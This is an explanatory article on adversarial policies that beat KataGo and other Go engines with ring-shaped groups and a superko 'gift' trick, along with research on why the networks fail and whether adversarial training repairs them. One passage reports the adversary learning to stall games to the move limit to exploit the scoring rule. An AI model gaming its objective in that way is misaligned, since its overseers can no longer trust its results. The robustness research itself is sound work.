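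Pelrine then gave the same bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and still won. Their ranks suggest the bot should have given him about three. A top professional who received nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its ring or captured important stones, but it did neither.

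He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source engine trained by self-play, at 100,000 visits each. The KataGo network was newer than the one the adversary had trained against and should have been at least as strong. These were individual games, so they show the attack can work at that level of search but don't give a win rate. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six games out of nine.

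The four games that Wang and colleagues annotate follow a similar timetable.

| Opponent | Inside group or frame in place | Ring surrounded | Engine resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

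In the even game against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, although it still had several liberties. The bot played on for almost 50 more moves before it resigned.

### Can weaker players do it?

There is much less evidence that players weaker than Pelrine can use the attack, though headlines about amateurs beating KataGo can give the impression that anyone can. Players in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* tried the method after seeing the adversary's games. One of them got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still lost, because the player's position on the rest of the board was so bad.

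Another participant won against a KataGo bot at 50 playouts. This is probably the win that a later forum discussion, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, credits to a player ranked 5 kyu, ten ranks below Pelrine. A player at that level would normally have no chance against such a bot. But it was one game, and 50 playouts, which are roughly the same as visits, is below the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues consider their victim superhuman.

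None of these players was a beginner. The adversary can look up KataGo's likely replies, but a person has to predict them, keep the outer stones alive and hold enough territory elsewhere, which takes ordinary Go skill.

The attack has also become harder for people to play since KataGo started training on ring positions. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it played without search, but *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the version of the attack that works on it as "difficult for humans to learn" and says it needs more precision when the engine searches more.

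### Do other engines have the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF used 80,000. With these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman.

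The adversary had another disadvantage in these matches because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, although it was playing a different engine. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would do. They are also too close, given the number of games, to show which engine is more vulnerable.

A win rate of a few percent is still far more than the adversary's general playing strength can explain. A 3.5% win rate normally means a player is about 575 Elo points weaker than the opponent. If ELF is well above the best humans, that gap would make the adversary a strong professional, but its actual rank on KGS was around 17 kyu.

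People have done better than the adversary against other engines. Pelrine has beaten Leela Zero, and other players have used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. *Adversarial policies in Go* also lists Golaxy, another Chinese engine, as vulnerable. The other players' wins matter because Pelrine belongs to the team that discovered the attack, and the wins over other engines rule out a bug specific to KataGo's code.

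### The best human player against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in every game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking.

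The match reports give KataGo's time but not its visits. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news item, says KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. If so, it probably had at least ten thousand visits per move, far more than recent networks need to be superhuman.

Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move by KataGo, as 천 (2026) reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. In the second he chose the "flying dagger", a long, well-studied opening sequence that settles a large area early and leaves less of the board on which to lose points. KataGo attacked strongly in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that he had thought for a while he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

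Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a quiet contest over territory with no major midgame fight. Shin had announced this plan in advance.

There is no sign that ring-shaped groups played any part in Shin's games, and none of the reports mentions one. Shin's approach was almost the reverse of Pelrine's. The ring attack lets KataGo build a huge lead and then overturns it with one enormous capture, while Shin started ahead and tried to avoid complications. The only detail that might suggest a ring attack is DoNews' claim that he killed a large white group in the second game. DoNews doesn't describe the group as a ring, and the newspaper's longer account of the game doesn't mention the capture. KataGo had also been training on ring positions for more than three years by then, so the attack would have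 been harder to use.

The scores give a rough idea of how much stronger KataGo was. At the start of the third game, Shin's two handicap stones gave him an estimated 18.5-point lead and 99% chance of winning. If the handicap was worth 17 or 18 points, he lost about 13 of them over the second game and about 6 over the third. He would probably have lost both games if he had played the same way from an even start, though he would then have had to take more risks.

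Two wins with this handicap were still a surprise, because KataGo had previously dominated professionals who received two stones. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he has lost to AI programs even with a two-stone start.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier. The Korean article *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin is the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and it mentions the two handicap stones.

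### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo, but an amateur who knew the ring attack could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and win. People disagree about whether to call such an engine "superhuman".

Many people who know Go well see no problem with calling KataGo superhuman. One of them, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, calls it "100% superhuman" and treats the Shin match as the first between the top human and an engine known to be that strong. Wang and colleagues also still call it superhuman, based on its estimated rating, which a few losses to an unusual strategy don't change much.

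The objection is that "superhuman" suggests no human can win, which is false for the versions Pelrine played. The rating is also hard to defend as a full measure of strength. Winning 14 of 15 games corresponds to a lead of about 460 Elo points, so on those games alone Pelrine would rank far above a 9-dan bot, though nobody believes he is the better player in general.

Those who call KataGo superhuman can reply that people needed a machine to find the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited it. That is a good reason not to credit humans with the discovery, but it matters less for judging the engine's strength. Wins by chess and Go professionals count even though they routinely prepare with computers.

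The word "superhuman" is reasonable if it refers to play against opponents who are trying to play good Go, which includes nearly everyone KataGo normally faces. It would mislead readers who took it to cover every opponent. JBXKata005 was the strongest bot on KGS when it lost those 14 games, and nobody could have told from its 9-dan rank that a 6-dan amateur could beat it almost every time.

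## Why does the engine misjudge ring-shaped groups?

KataGo usually judges a ring position correctly if someone changes a single stone so that the ring no longer closes. In a LessWrong discussion in early 2023, Wu suggested that this is because the network has learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group but counts the same liberties repeatedly when the group forms a large ring.

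### How a network could count liberties

The liberties of a large group can be far apart, but information moves only one point per convolutional layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to add them up as information passes from point to point.

Wu suggests that running totals travel along the group in each direction. If a total of 3 reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, the total that continues west is 4. For a chain of stones numbered from left to right, the rule is

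Rₜ₊₁(i) = Rₜ(i − 1) + ℓ(i − 1).

Here ℓ(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i, and Rₜ(i) is the total that has reached stone i from the left after t steps. Another total arrives from the right in the same way. Adding both totals to the stone's own liberties gives an estimate for the whole group.

Passing totals of liberties from stone to stone gives the correct count for a chain with two ends, because the total from the left stops growing once it includes every stone on that side. It also works for a group with branches, as long as no total goes back the way it came. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep going round, and each lap adds all the liberties again.

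The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured from KataGo. A ring of 24 stones has five liberties, each next to only one stone. Each of the network's 40 blocks of layers passes liberty totals one step along the ring, with no record of which stones a total has already passed through. Each liberty's contribution reaches a stone from both directions and comes round again 24 steps later.

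| Stone's distance from the liberty, clockwise | Arrives clockwise at step | Arrives anticlockwise at step | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 29 | 19 | 3 |
| 12 | 12, 36 | 12, 36 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 4, 28 | 3 |

The engine counts each liberty three or four times, so it estimates that a group with 5 liberties has between 15 and 20. A group with 15 liberties would win almost any race, so its owner would have no reason to defend it. In the diagram that opened the previous section, counting the ring's three liberties twice would be enough to make a lost race look won.

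Wu expects no trouble with small rings, although the rule, taken literally, would do even worse on them than on large ones. In the ring of eight stones around a one-point eye, it would count each liberty ten or eleven times. Wu's reason is that a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Small rings are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to count eyes.

To count correctly on large rings, the network would need to track extra information, such as where each part of a total came from. This would use some of its capacity, and because the layers don't share weights, the network would have to learn the procedure separately in each layer that uses it. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that training does little to reinforce this procedure.

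The mistake is also often harmless when a ring does appear. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, points out that many ring-shaped groups are alive. Normally an eye is "false" if the owner will have to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a ring, those stones are also connected around the rest of the ring, so two false eyes can be enough for the group to live. A network that overrates such a group then classifies it correctly by accident.

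Wu was more than 70% confident, but only in the general idea that the main causes are the convolutional design and the shortage of examples. He wrote that he had no "explicit evidence or confirmation" that the network uses the double-counting rule. Other participants knew of one group that had tried to trace a problem related to liberty counting inside a Go network but had made little progress.

The simplest version of the hypothesis, that the network miscounts liberties, can't fully explain why KataGo's forecast often stays confident until the ring must be down to its last few liberties. KataGo's inputs already include liberty counts of up to three, which are correct for rings too. In the forum post, Wu allows for a broader error, in which the network adds up eyes or some general measure of safety in the same way.

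### What happens when the ring is broken

One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the explanation. He had compared positions in which a large group surrounds a smaller one, and KataGo went wrong only when the surrounding group linked back to itself. When he broke the link without letting the inner group escape, the error disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring.

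Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons between positions that differed only slightly. In a position from one of Pelrine's games, they changed the colour of one stone in the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't affect the liberties, the best next moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

These comparisons are good evidence that KataGo's problem is the ring itself, not long liberty races in general. They don't show how the error arises. Double counting would produce this pattern, but so would any other shortcut that fails on closed loops.

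Wang and colleagues also found a position that KataGo misjudged even though its ring was missing one stone. The counting rule wouldn't predict this, because if totals pass only between touching stones, the gap should stop them. The network may treat stones as connected when it expects their owner to be able to connect them, but nobody has tested this.

### Do the errors always favour the ring?

Overcounting should make a ring look too safe. If the ring belongs to KataGo's opponent, this could lead KataGo to mistake a win for a loss. A player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* noticed something like this in the adversary's games. KataGo had a chance to kill the adversary's large ring-shaped group, but started a complicated ko fight or played elsewhere.

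Another participant argued that errors in both directions are normal when a network hasn't learned a concept. Engines trained purely by self-play sometimes try to escape a ladder that works and sometimes treat one that doesn't work as a threat.

The forum example doesn't show whether KataGo both overestimates and underestimates the strength of the rings themselves. Overcounting would explain why an opponent's ring looks too strong, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a ring that consistently looked too weak.

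### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each main layer of the network they attacked has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. They ran pairs of nearly identical positions through the network, without search, and compared the activations layer by layer.

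In layer 25, a position with a ring and the same position with the ring broken produced fairly similar activations. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board, most clearly the two that the team labelled M4 and K15. They stood out both in the position from Pelrine's game, where the versions differ by one stone, and in a much simpler position that the team built by hand.

The same channels also differed, but less strongly, in a position where the ring was alive anyway. In the control case, the ring was already broken and the team moved a stone that had no effect on it. M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual there, so they don't react to every small change on the board.

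The team also compared nine versions of KataGo from different stages of training. The last two had trained on ring positions, and their activations differed from those of the attacked network much more than an equal amount of ordinary training would explain. In layer 26, the newest version differed most in the same few channels that had changed when the ring was broken.

This links the channels to the error but doesn't show that they cause it. The versions trained on rings already begin to diverge clearly around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be where the problem starts.

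The channels could also be carrying a result the network has already computed, such as who is winning. Breaking the ring changes KataGo's evaluation of the whole game, so a channel holding that evaluation would also change across the whole board. The sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, which would fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by altering the channels directly and checking whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring changes.

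### A network without convolutional layers

Every engine known in 2023 to be vulnerable to ring attacks was convolutional, or probably so in the case of the closed Chinese programs. Wu had checked three independent engines by hand, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them badly misjudged rings. He said he had no idea whether a different type of network would do better.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this with a vision transformer, a design that KataGo's own project also turned to in 2026. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, here two by two points each, and uses attention to let every patch exchange information with every other patch in a single layer. Information from one side of a ring could therefore reach the other side without passing through the stones in between.

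The team kept KataGo's inputs and outputs but replaced the convolutional layers between them with a transformer. They trained a 4-layer version by self-play, used its games to start training an 8-layer one, and repeated the process to reach 16 layers. All the training games came from these transformers, so the final network wasn't trained on the judgements of a convolutional engine. Training took the equivalent of about 563 days on one V100 GPU, a small fraction of what KataGo had used.

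The transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation, but with enough search it reached about the level of the best humans. The team estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. A version with 64 search threads reached ninth place on the KGS server.

That version also played three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang (7 dan) and splitting two with Ryan Li (4 dan). In the game he won, Li played the flying dagger opening, which had also been a weakness of early KataGo networks. KataGo's developers had fixed it by adding positions from the opening to the training games, but the team didn't have those positions, so the transformer developed the same weakness despite its different design.

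A transformer-based engine was also vulnerable to ring-shaped groups. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

In one of those wins, described in *Vision transformer*, the adversary claims the centre on move 17 and has its inside group in place by move 49. The transformer finishes the ring around it on move 248. It captures the inside group on move 255, but the adversary plays back into the empty space and forms a new one. By move 283 the transformer can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it on move 335.

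Pelrine also beat the transformer, which ran at 65,536 visits with 64 threads. He gave his outer groups plenty of liberties so that the engine could break out only if it detected the danger early. This was his easiest win against the engines in the second study.

The team also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board, which has much less to keep track of. Black was winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%, which was about right. Breaking the ring therefore removes the error in a transformer, just as it does in KataGo.

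### What the transformer rules out

*Vision transformer* concludes that convolutional layers are not the root cause. Its experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without them, but they could still contribute to it in KataGo, because two designs could fail in similar ways for different reasons.

A comparison with a small convolutional network makes it less likely that the weakness has a separate cause in each architecture. The team trained this network by self-play with settings similar to the transformer's, and it lost heavily to the adversary that had trained against the transformer. In both networks, the weakness to the original adversary appeared early and grew as they got stronger. It appeared at a lower playing strength in the convolutional network, so transformers may be slightly more resistant.

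A 16-layer transformer might also be too shallow to analyse a full-size board well. The researchers argue against this explanation because the transformer remained highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, which should be easier for a shallow network to analyse. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

Another limitation is the amount of compute the attack required. The adversary's extra training took 409 V100-days, about 73% of what the transformer itself had used. But the adversary was still winning with ring-shaped groups, and the 2.5% result needed no extra training.

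These results weaken the part of Wu's hypothesis that attributes the error to convolution, but the rest could still be right. Attention allows a network to compare distant points directly but doesn't force it to, so a transformer could also learn to add up liberties along a group without checking for repeats. If rings are too rare for training to favor the better method, both kinds of network could learn this simpler one.

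The researchers suspect self-play instead. A network that only plays an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. This is plausible, but an experiment on another new design suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the error either.

### Mixing the two designs

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju et al. (2024) combined convolution and attention in a network called ResTNet. Their full-size version has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, arranged so that the network processes local patterns before comparing distant parts of the board. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks.

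Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, yet the convolutional one still misjudged rings. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the result supports the idea that a shortage of examples matters more than where the games come from.

ResTNet did better on every test.

| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
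| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Accuracy in predicting ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Win rate against four older KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The first row is a mean squared error over 24 of the adversary's published games. The network predicts the owner of each point on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, with 0 meaning complete uncertainty. If the average covers only the ring's stones, as the high values suggest, predicting the wrong owner with full confidence every time would score 4, and predicting 0 every time would score 1. On that reading, the convolutional network was badly wrong, and ResTNet's error of 1.07 is no better than always predicting 0.

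In the second test, each network played 720 games from positions in which a ring was already on the board. To survive, it had to recognise the danger and find the right sequence of moves. ResTNet lost 24% of these games instead of 70%, which is a real improvement. But the adversary had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues didn't train a new one against ResTNet. The vision transformer results show that doing so can make a large difference.

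The ladder result is useful because ladders, like rings, depend on stones far away. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. ResTNet's better accuracy therefore means that its existing layers contained more of the relevant information. Combining the two designs seems to help with long-distance patterns in general, including rings.

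### Why doesn't search correct the mistake?

KataGo's value head overrates every position the search reaches in which the ring is still on the board, so defending doesn't look necessary. With unlimited search, KataGo would find the capture and avoid it.

The search finds the danger only if it follows a particular sequence of moves almost to the capture. Suppose the important move gets a tenth of the visits at every turn. Then one visit in a thousand follows the sequence for three moves, and one in a hundred million follows it for eight. In reality the search shifts its visits as the evaluations change, but here the evaluations hardly change until the capture is close.

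Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo would have needed to win ten games that it lost at 1,600 visits. Pelrine identified the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and the team reran the search from there with more visits.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
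| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

An engine that searches more may win more games only because the adversary predicts its moves less well, or because the engine forms fewer rings. This test avoided both problems by starting from fixed positions where the ring was already there, so the improvement came from extra search helping KataGo find the right move.

But these games came from the earlier version of the adversary, which set shorter traps. The team took five more positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary at a million visits, and gave it a billion visits in each. According to Wang and colleagues, a billion visits is around a hundred times the search used in typical computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions, though they were probably harder than average because they came from games it had already lost at a million visits.

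*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that the losing move can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so a longer trap can defeat a deeper search. A person who understands the ring can see the danger without calculating the whole sequence.

Search works better when the network's first guess is roughly right. One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* argued that the network only has to judge rings well enough for search to correct the remaining errors. Search managed this in the transformer's 11-by-11 position, where increasing the visits from 512 to 2,048 lowered White's estimated chance of winning from 79.9% to 6.5%. On a full-size board against a trained adversary, however, even 65,536 visits weren't enough.

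### Does KataGo have the concept of a liberty?

The definition of a liberty is the same for every shape, so a beginner who knows the rules can count the liberties of a ring without having seen one before. That KataGo misjudges rings might therefore suggest that it never learned the definition. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* takes roughly this view when it says that the best engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn".

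The LessWrong discussion of this led to a disagreement about the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts describe the world so well that very different learners will converge on them. One participant saw KataGo as evidence against the hypothesis. Liberties are about as clear as a concept can be, yet KataGo seems to have learned something that matches them in almost every normal game and fails badly when an opponent exploits the difference.

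Wu answered that Go allows two simple concepts of a group's liberties, and normal games contain very little evidence about which is right. One is the set of empty points next to the group, with each point counted once. The other is a sum, found by moving along the group and adding up the liberties at each stone, with a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides. The set is mathematically neater, but the sum is easier to compute because it needs less memory. Programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places a program has already visited, so that it works on trees but fails on loops.

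On this account, KataGo has learned a simple approximation to liberties. Another participant said that it had "almost learned" the natural concept. This fits the evidence from broken rings better than the claim that KataGo has no concept of liberties, since it evaluates very similar positions correctly when the group doesn't form a closed ring.

Part of the disagreement is over what "concept" means. KataGo probably has the concept of a liberty if that only requires tracking the right quantity in nearly all the positions that normally occur, but it lacks the concept if that requires applying the definition to unfamiliar cases. The stricter meaning matters more for an engine facing a hostile opponent, because the opponent can steer the game into unfamiliar positions.

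It is unclear whether more examples would teach KataGo the general rule. One participant imagined a network that couldn't recognise rings in general however long it trained. It might learn to handle rings in the top left corner, then lose to rings in the top right, and so on around the board. Wu was more hopeful. He expected enough ring positions to push KataGo towards a better method, and its predictions for many of them were already improving after two months of training.

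## Did training on the failing positions fix KataGo?

Training on the failing positions protected KataGo against the original cyclic adversary. But newly trained cyclic attacks won between 47% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits against repaired networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. Researchers also found an attack that doesn't use cyclic groups.

### Earlier repairs by hand

KataGo's developers had dealt with individual weaknesses before, for example by adding ladder information to the network's input. The moves of a ladder are almost entirely forced, so ordinary code can play it out in advance and give the network the result.

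It would be difficult to do the same for rings, because no short calculation can determine whether a ring dies. That depends on the liberties and eyes of the ring, the group inside it and the groups outside it, and sometimes on a ko fight. The better precedent was the flying dagger opening, for which the developers had started some self-play games from chosen positions.

The most extreme case of this kind of training involved a problem from the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. Wu describes it in a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Problem 120 fills the whole board and depends on a very rare formation called a hanezeki, in which one side has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty left. In an ordinary game the opponent could simply capture a group like that, but here capturing it at the wrong moment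 loses a larger race. Wu calls normal Go programs "basically hopeless" at this problem.

Wu trained a version of KataGo on games that all started from this position. About halfway through a week of training, it began to find moves he hadn't seen in other analyses. Enthusiasts continued the training and combined it with their own analysis. By February 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, their main line was 205 moves long and ended with White one point ahead.

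This shows that KataGo can learn to handle a very strange position if it trains on little else. Rings are harder to learn because they come in many forms and KataGo also has to stay good at normal Go.

Wu's work on the 9-by-9 board is a closer comparison because the training included many positions that KataGo had misjudged. He trained a network for several months on games generated by three personal graphics cards, and released it as KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. The network became much stronger on small boards, but the opening book Wu built with it still contains many side variations with doubtful evaluations, such as a 70% chance of winning. Perfect analysis would show each of these positions to be a certain win, a certain loss or an even result.

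### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, the KataGo project began using hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy to start 0.08% of its self-play games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* calls this positional adversarial training.

As in any other self-play, KataGo plays both sides of these games, and nobody specifies which side should win. But these games start with a ring already on the board. If the capture is close enough for the search to find, the attacking side makes it, and the label records a loss for the ring's owner.

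Go players online soon found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. As the project added these, the share of games with a prepared start grew to a few tenths of a percent. The researchers explain that they used a much larger share in their own later experiment because they cared most about robustness and were more willing than Wu to give up some general playing strength for it. This difference in priorities may be one reason KataGo's share stayed small.

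The original adversary's win rate fell sharply, but only after several hundred million more training steps. KataGo's main network trained for about 970 million steps between December 2022 and May 2023, so the fix took months to work. The adversary eventually stopped winning.

### New ring attacks on the repaired networks

Wang and colleagues were the first to attack a repaired network. They continued training their cyclic adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had been training on ring positions for five months. The new version won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, about half the original success rate. This is still remarkable because the original version loses to human novices.

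The later study attacked two more networks.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Extra training (V100-days) | Total training, as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring (same adversary) | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | about 1,700 | 6% |
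| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 9% |
| May 2024 | Ring (same adversary) | 65,536 | 56% | 293 | 9% |

Each of these adversaries started as a copy of an earlier one. "Extra training" covers only the training after the copying, while the last column also includes the training of earlier versions, starting from random weights. The percentages use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues used, so the original adversary's training comes to 10% of KataGo's compute here instead of 14%.

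To attack the December 2023 network, the researchers first trained an adversary against a KataGo network from August, then switched to newer networks as the project released them. The resulting adversary almost always builds the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect this is because KataGo's training had blocked other versions of the attack.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the team's website, follows one of the adversary's wins at 65,536 visits. The outline of the inside group is visible by about move 65, and KataGo has loosely surrounded it by move 98. The adversary finishes its characteristic shape on move 122 and starts to close in on the ring. KataGo has its last chance to escape on move 210 and loses the ring on move 217.

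The team told Wu about the attack, and in February 2024 he added positions from it to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. It fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair.

The researchers then trained a third adversary against the May 2024 network. It started from the adversary of May 2023 and needed only 293 more V100-days, about a quarter of what each of the previous two ring attacks had taken. The team stopped training while the win rate was still rising, because games against a deeper search had come to require too much compute. At 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as this network needs to be superhuman, KataGo lost 56% of the games.

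This adversary makes a larger, more elongated ring. In one game KataGo completes the ring on move 198, which makes its capture unavoidable, although the capture doesn't come until move 233. The adversary had connected some of its outer stones earlier, which gave them more liberties. The annotation suggests that this forced KataGo to look further ahead to see the danger in time.

KataGo was probably already vulnerable to the larger ring before February 2024, and the positions Wu added that month didn't remove the weakness. The same adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%.

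### The 92% figure and what the repair cost

The introduction to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that further training the original adversary raised its win rate against the repaired KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence. It doesn't give KataGo's visit count for either win rate.

The 8% figure fits the attack on the May 2024 network. Training that adversary from the original version, including the step through the May 2023 adversary, took 1,448 V100-days. That is 7.9% of the roughly 18,400 V100-days KataGo trained between the start of the repair and May 2024. This adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and does worse as KataGo searches more, so the 92% win rate must come from a lower visit count. It was most likely 512, since the adversary had to win 90% of its training games at about that level before it moved on to 1,024.

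The comparison also overstates the compute used for the defence, because nearly all of those 18,400 V100-days went into ordinary self-play. If games from prepared positions took as much compute as other games and made up between 0.08% and 0.3% of the total, they used between 15 and 55 V100-days. Each of the new attacks took several times as much. The researchers agree that stopping a known attack takes little compute compared with finding one, which leaves some hope that training against enough attacks could eventually protect KataGo.

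### The gift attack

To find a different kind of attack, the team took an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to win 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

This simplified position shows the lower left corner of a larger board. X is the adversary, O is KataGo, and O's outer stones are safe.

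```
    A B C D
5   O O O .
4   X X O .
3   . X O .
2   X X O O
1   . O . O
```

X's group has one eye, at A3, and is dead. KataGo doesn't need to play here, though it could connect at C1 as a precaution. Instead it plays A1. That leaves its stones at A1 and B1 with only one liberty, and X captures both by playing C1.

KataGo cannot reply at B1 to capture the stone at C1, because that would recreate the position in the diagram, which the superko rule forbids. X plays B1 on the next turn, A1 becomes a second eye, and the group that was dead is now alive.

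KataGo could still rescue the situation by starting a ko fight, so the attacker has to avoid leaving it any good threats.

The gift is harmful because these games use positional superko, which forbids any repeat of an earlier board. Situational superko forbids a repeat only if the same player is also next to move. It would allow the recapture, because it is KataGo's turn in the diagram and would be X's turn afterward. The gift would then be harmless, though KataGo still wouldn't gain anything by offering it.

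In the annotated example, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, and little looks suspicious for the first hundred moves. It first offers the adversary two stones on move 206, when losing them doesn't matter, and does so repeatedly after that. On move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so capturing another pair would now save the adversary's whole group. KataGo offers a pair on move 344. The adversary takes the stones, KataGo can't recapture, and the group has two eyes by move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses the game.

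### Why the network overlooks the rule

KataGo's network receives the rules of the game and a marker on every move that superko currently forbids. The marker can't help the network on its own when KataGo is deciding whether to offer the stones, because they are still on the board and the recapture isn't yet a possible move. The network would have to work out in advance that the recapture will be illegal.

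Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule, so the network evidently hasn't learned that the rule matters here. His best guess is that it has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in real games with a different order of moves that makes them harmless. Its training data therefore contained plenty of evidence that the shape is safe, and very little that one order of moves makes it disastrous.

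This resembles his explanation of the ring error, in which the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group. But the gift attack takes only two or three moves, so a shallow search can find the problem. Although both the policy head and the value head get the position wrong, KataGo escapes more easily as its visits increase. At high visits the gift attack fails, while the ring attacks still work.

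The flaw also seems to be older than the network the adversary beat. After the team reported the attack, Wu checked earlier KataGo networks and found that they misevaluate the same positions. But the adversary does badly against many of them, probably because it had learned to lead one particular network into those positions.

After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

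The adversary's own training had a similar flaw. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked like wins at the limit but would have been losses if play had continued. They first counted games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced their share of all games from 59% to 22%. They then scored these games lower than the worst possible ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

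### People against the repaired networks

Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the original ring attack, beat the December 2023 network with all three new attacks, but only one was fairly easy to learn.

He won with the gift attack in March 2024 against KataGo playing without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the positions and keep the rest of the board under control, but KataGo never offered the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attacker also has to balance the value of moves across the whole board so that KataGo rates the gift highly, a balance that is hard for a person to judge.

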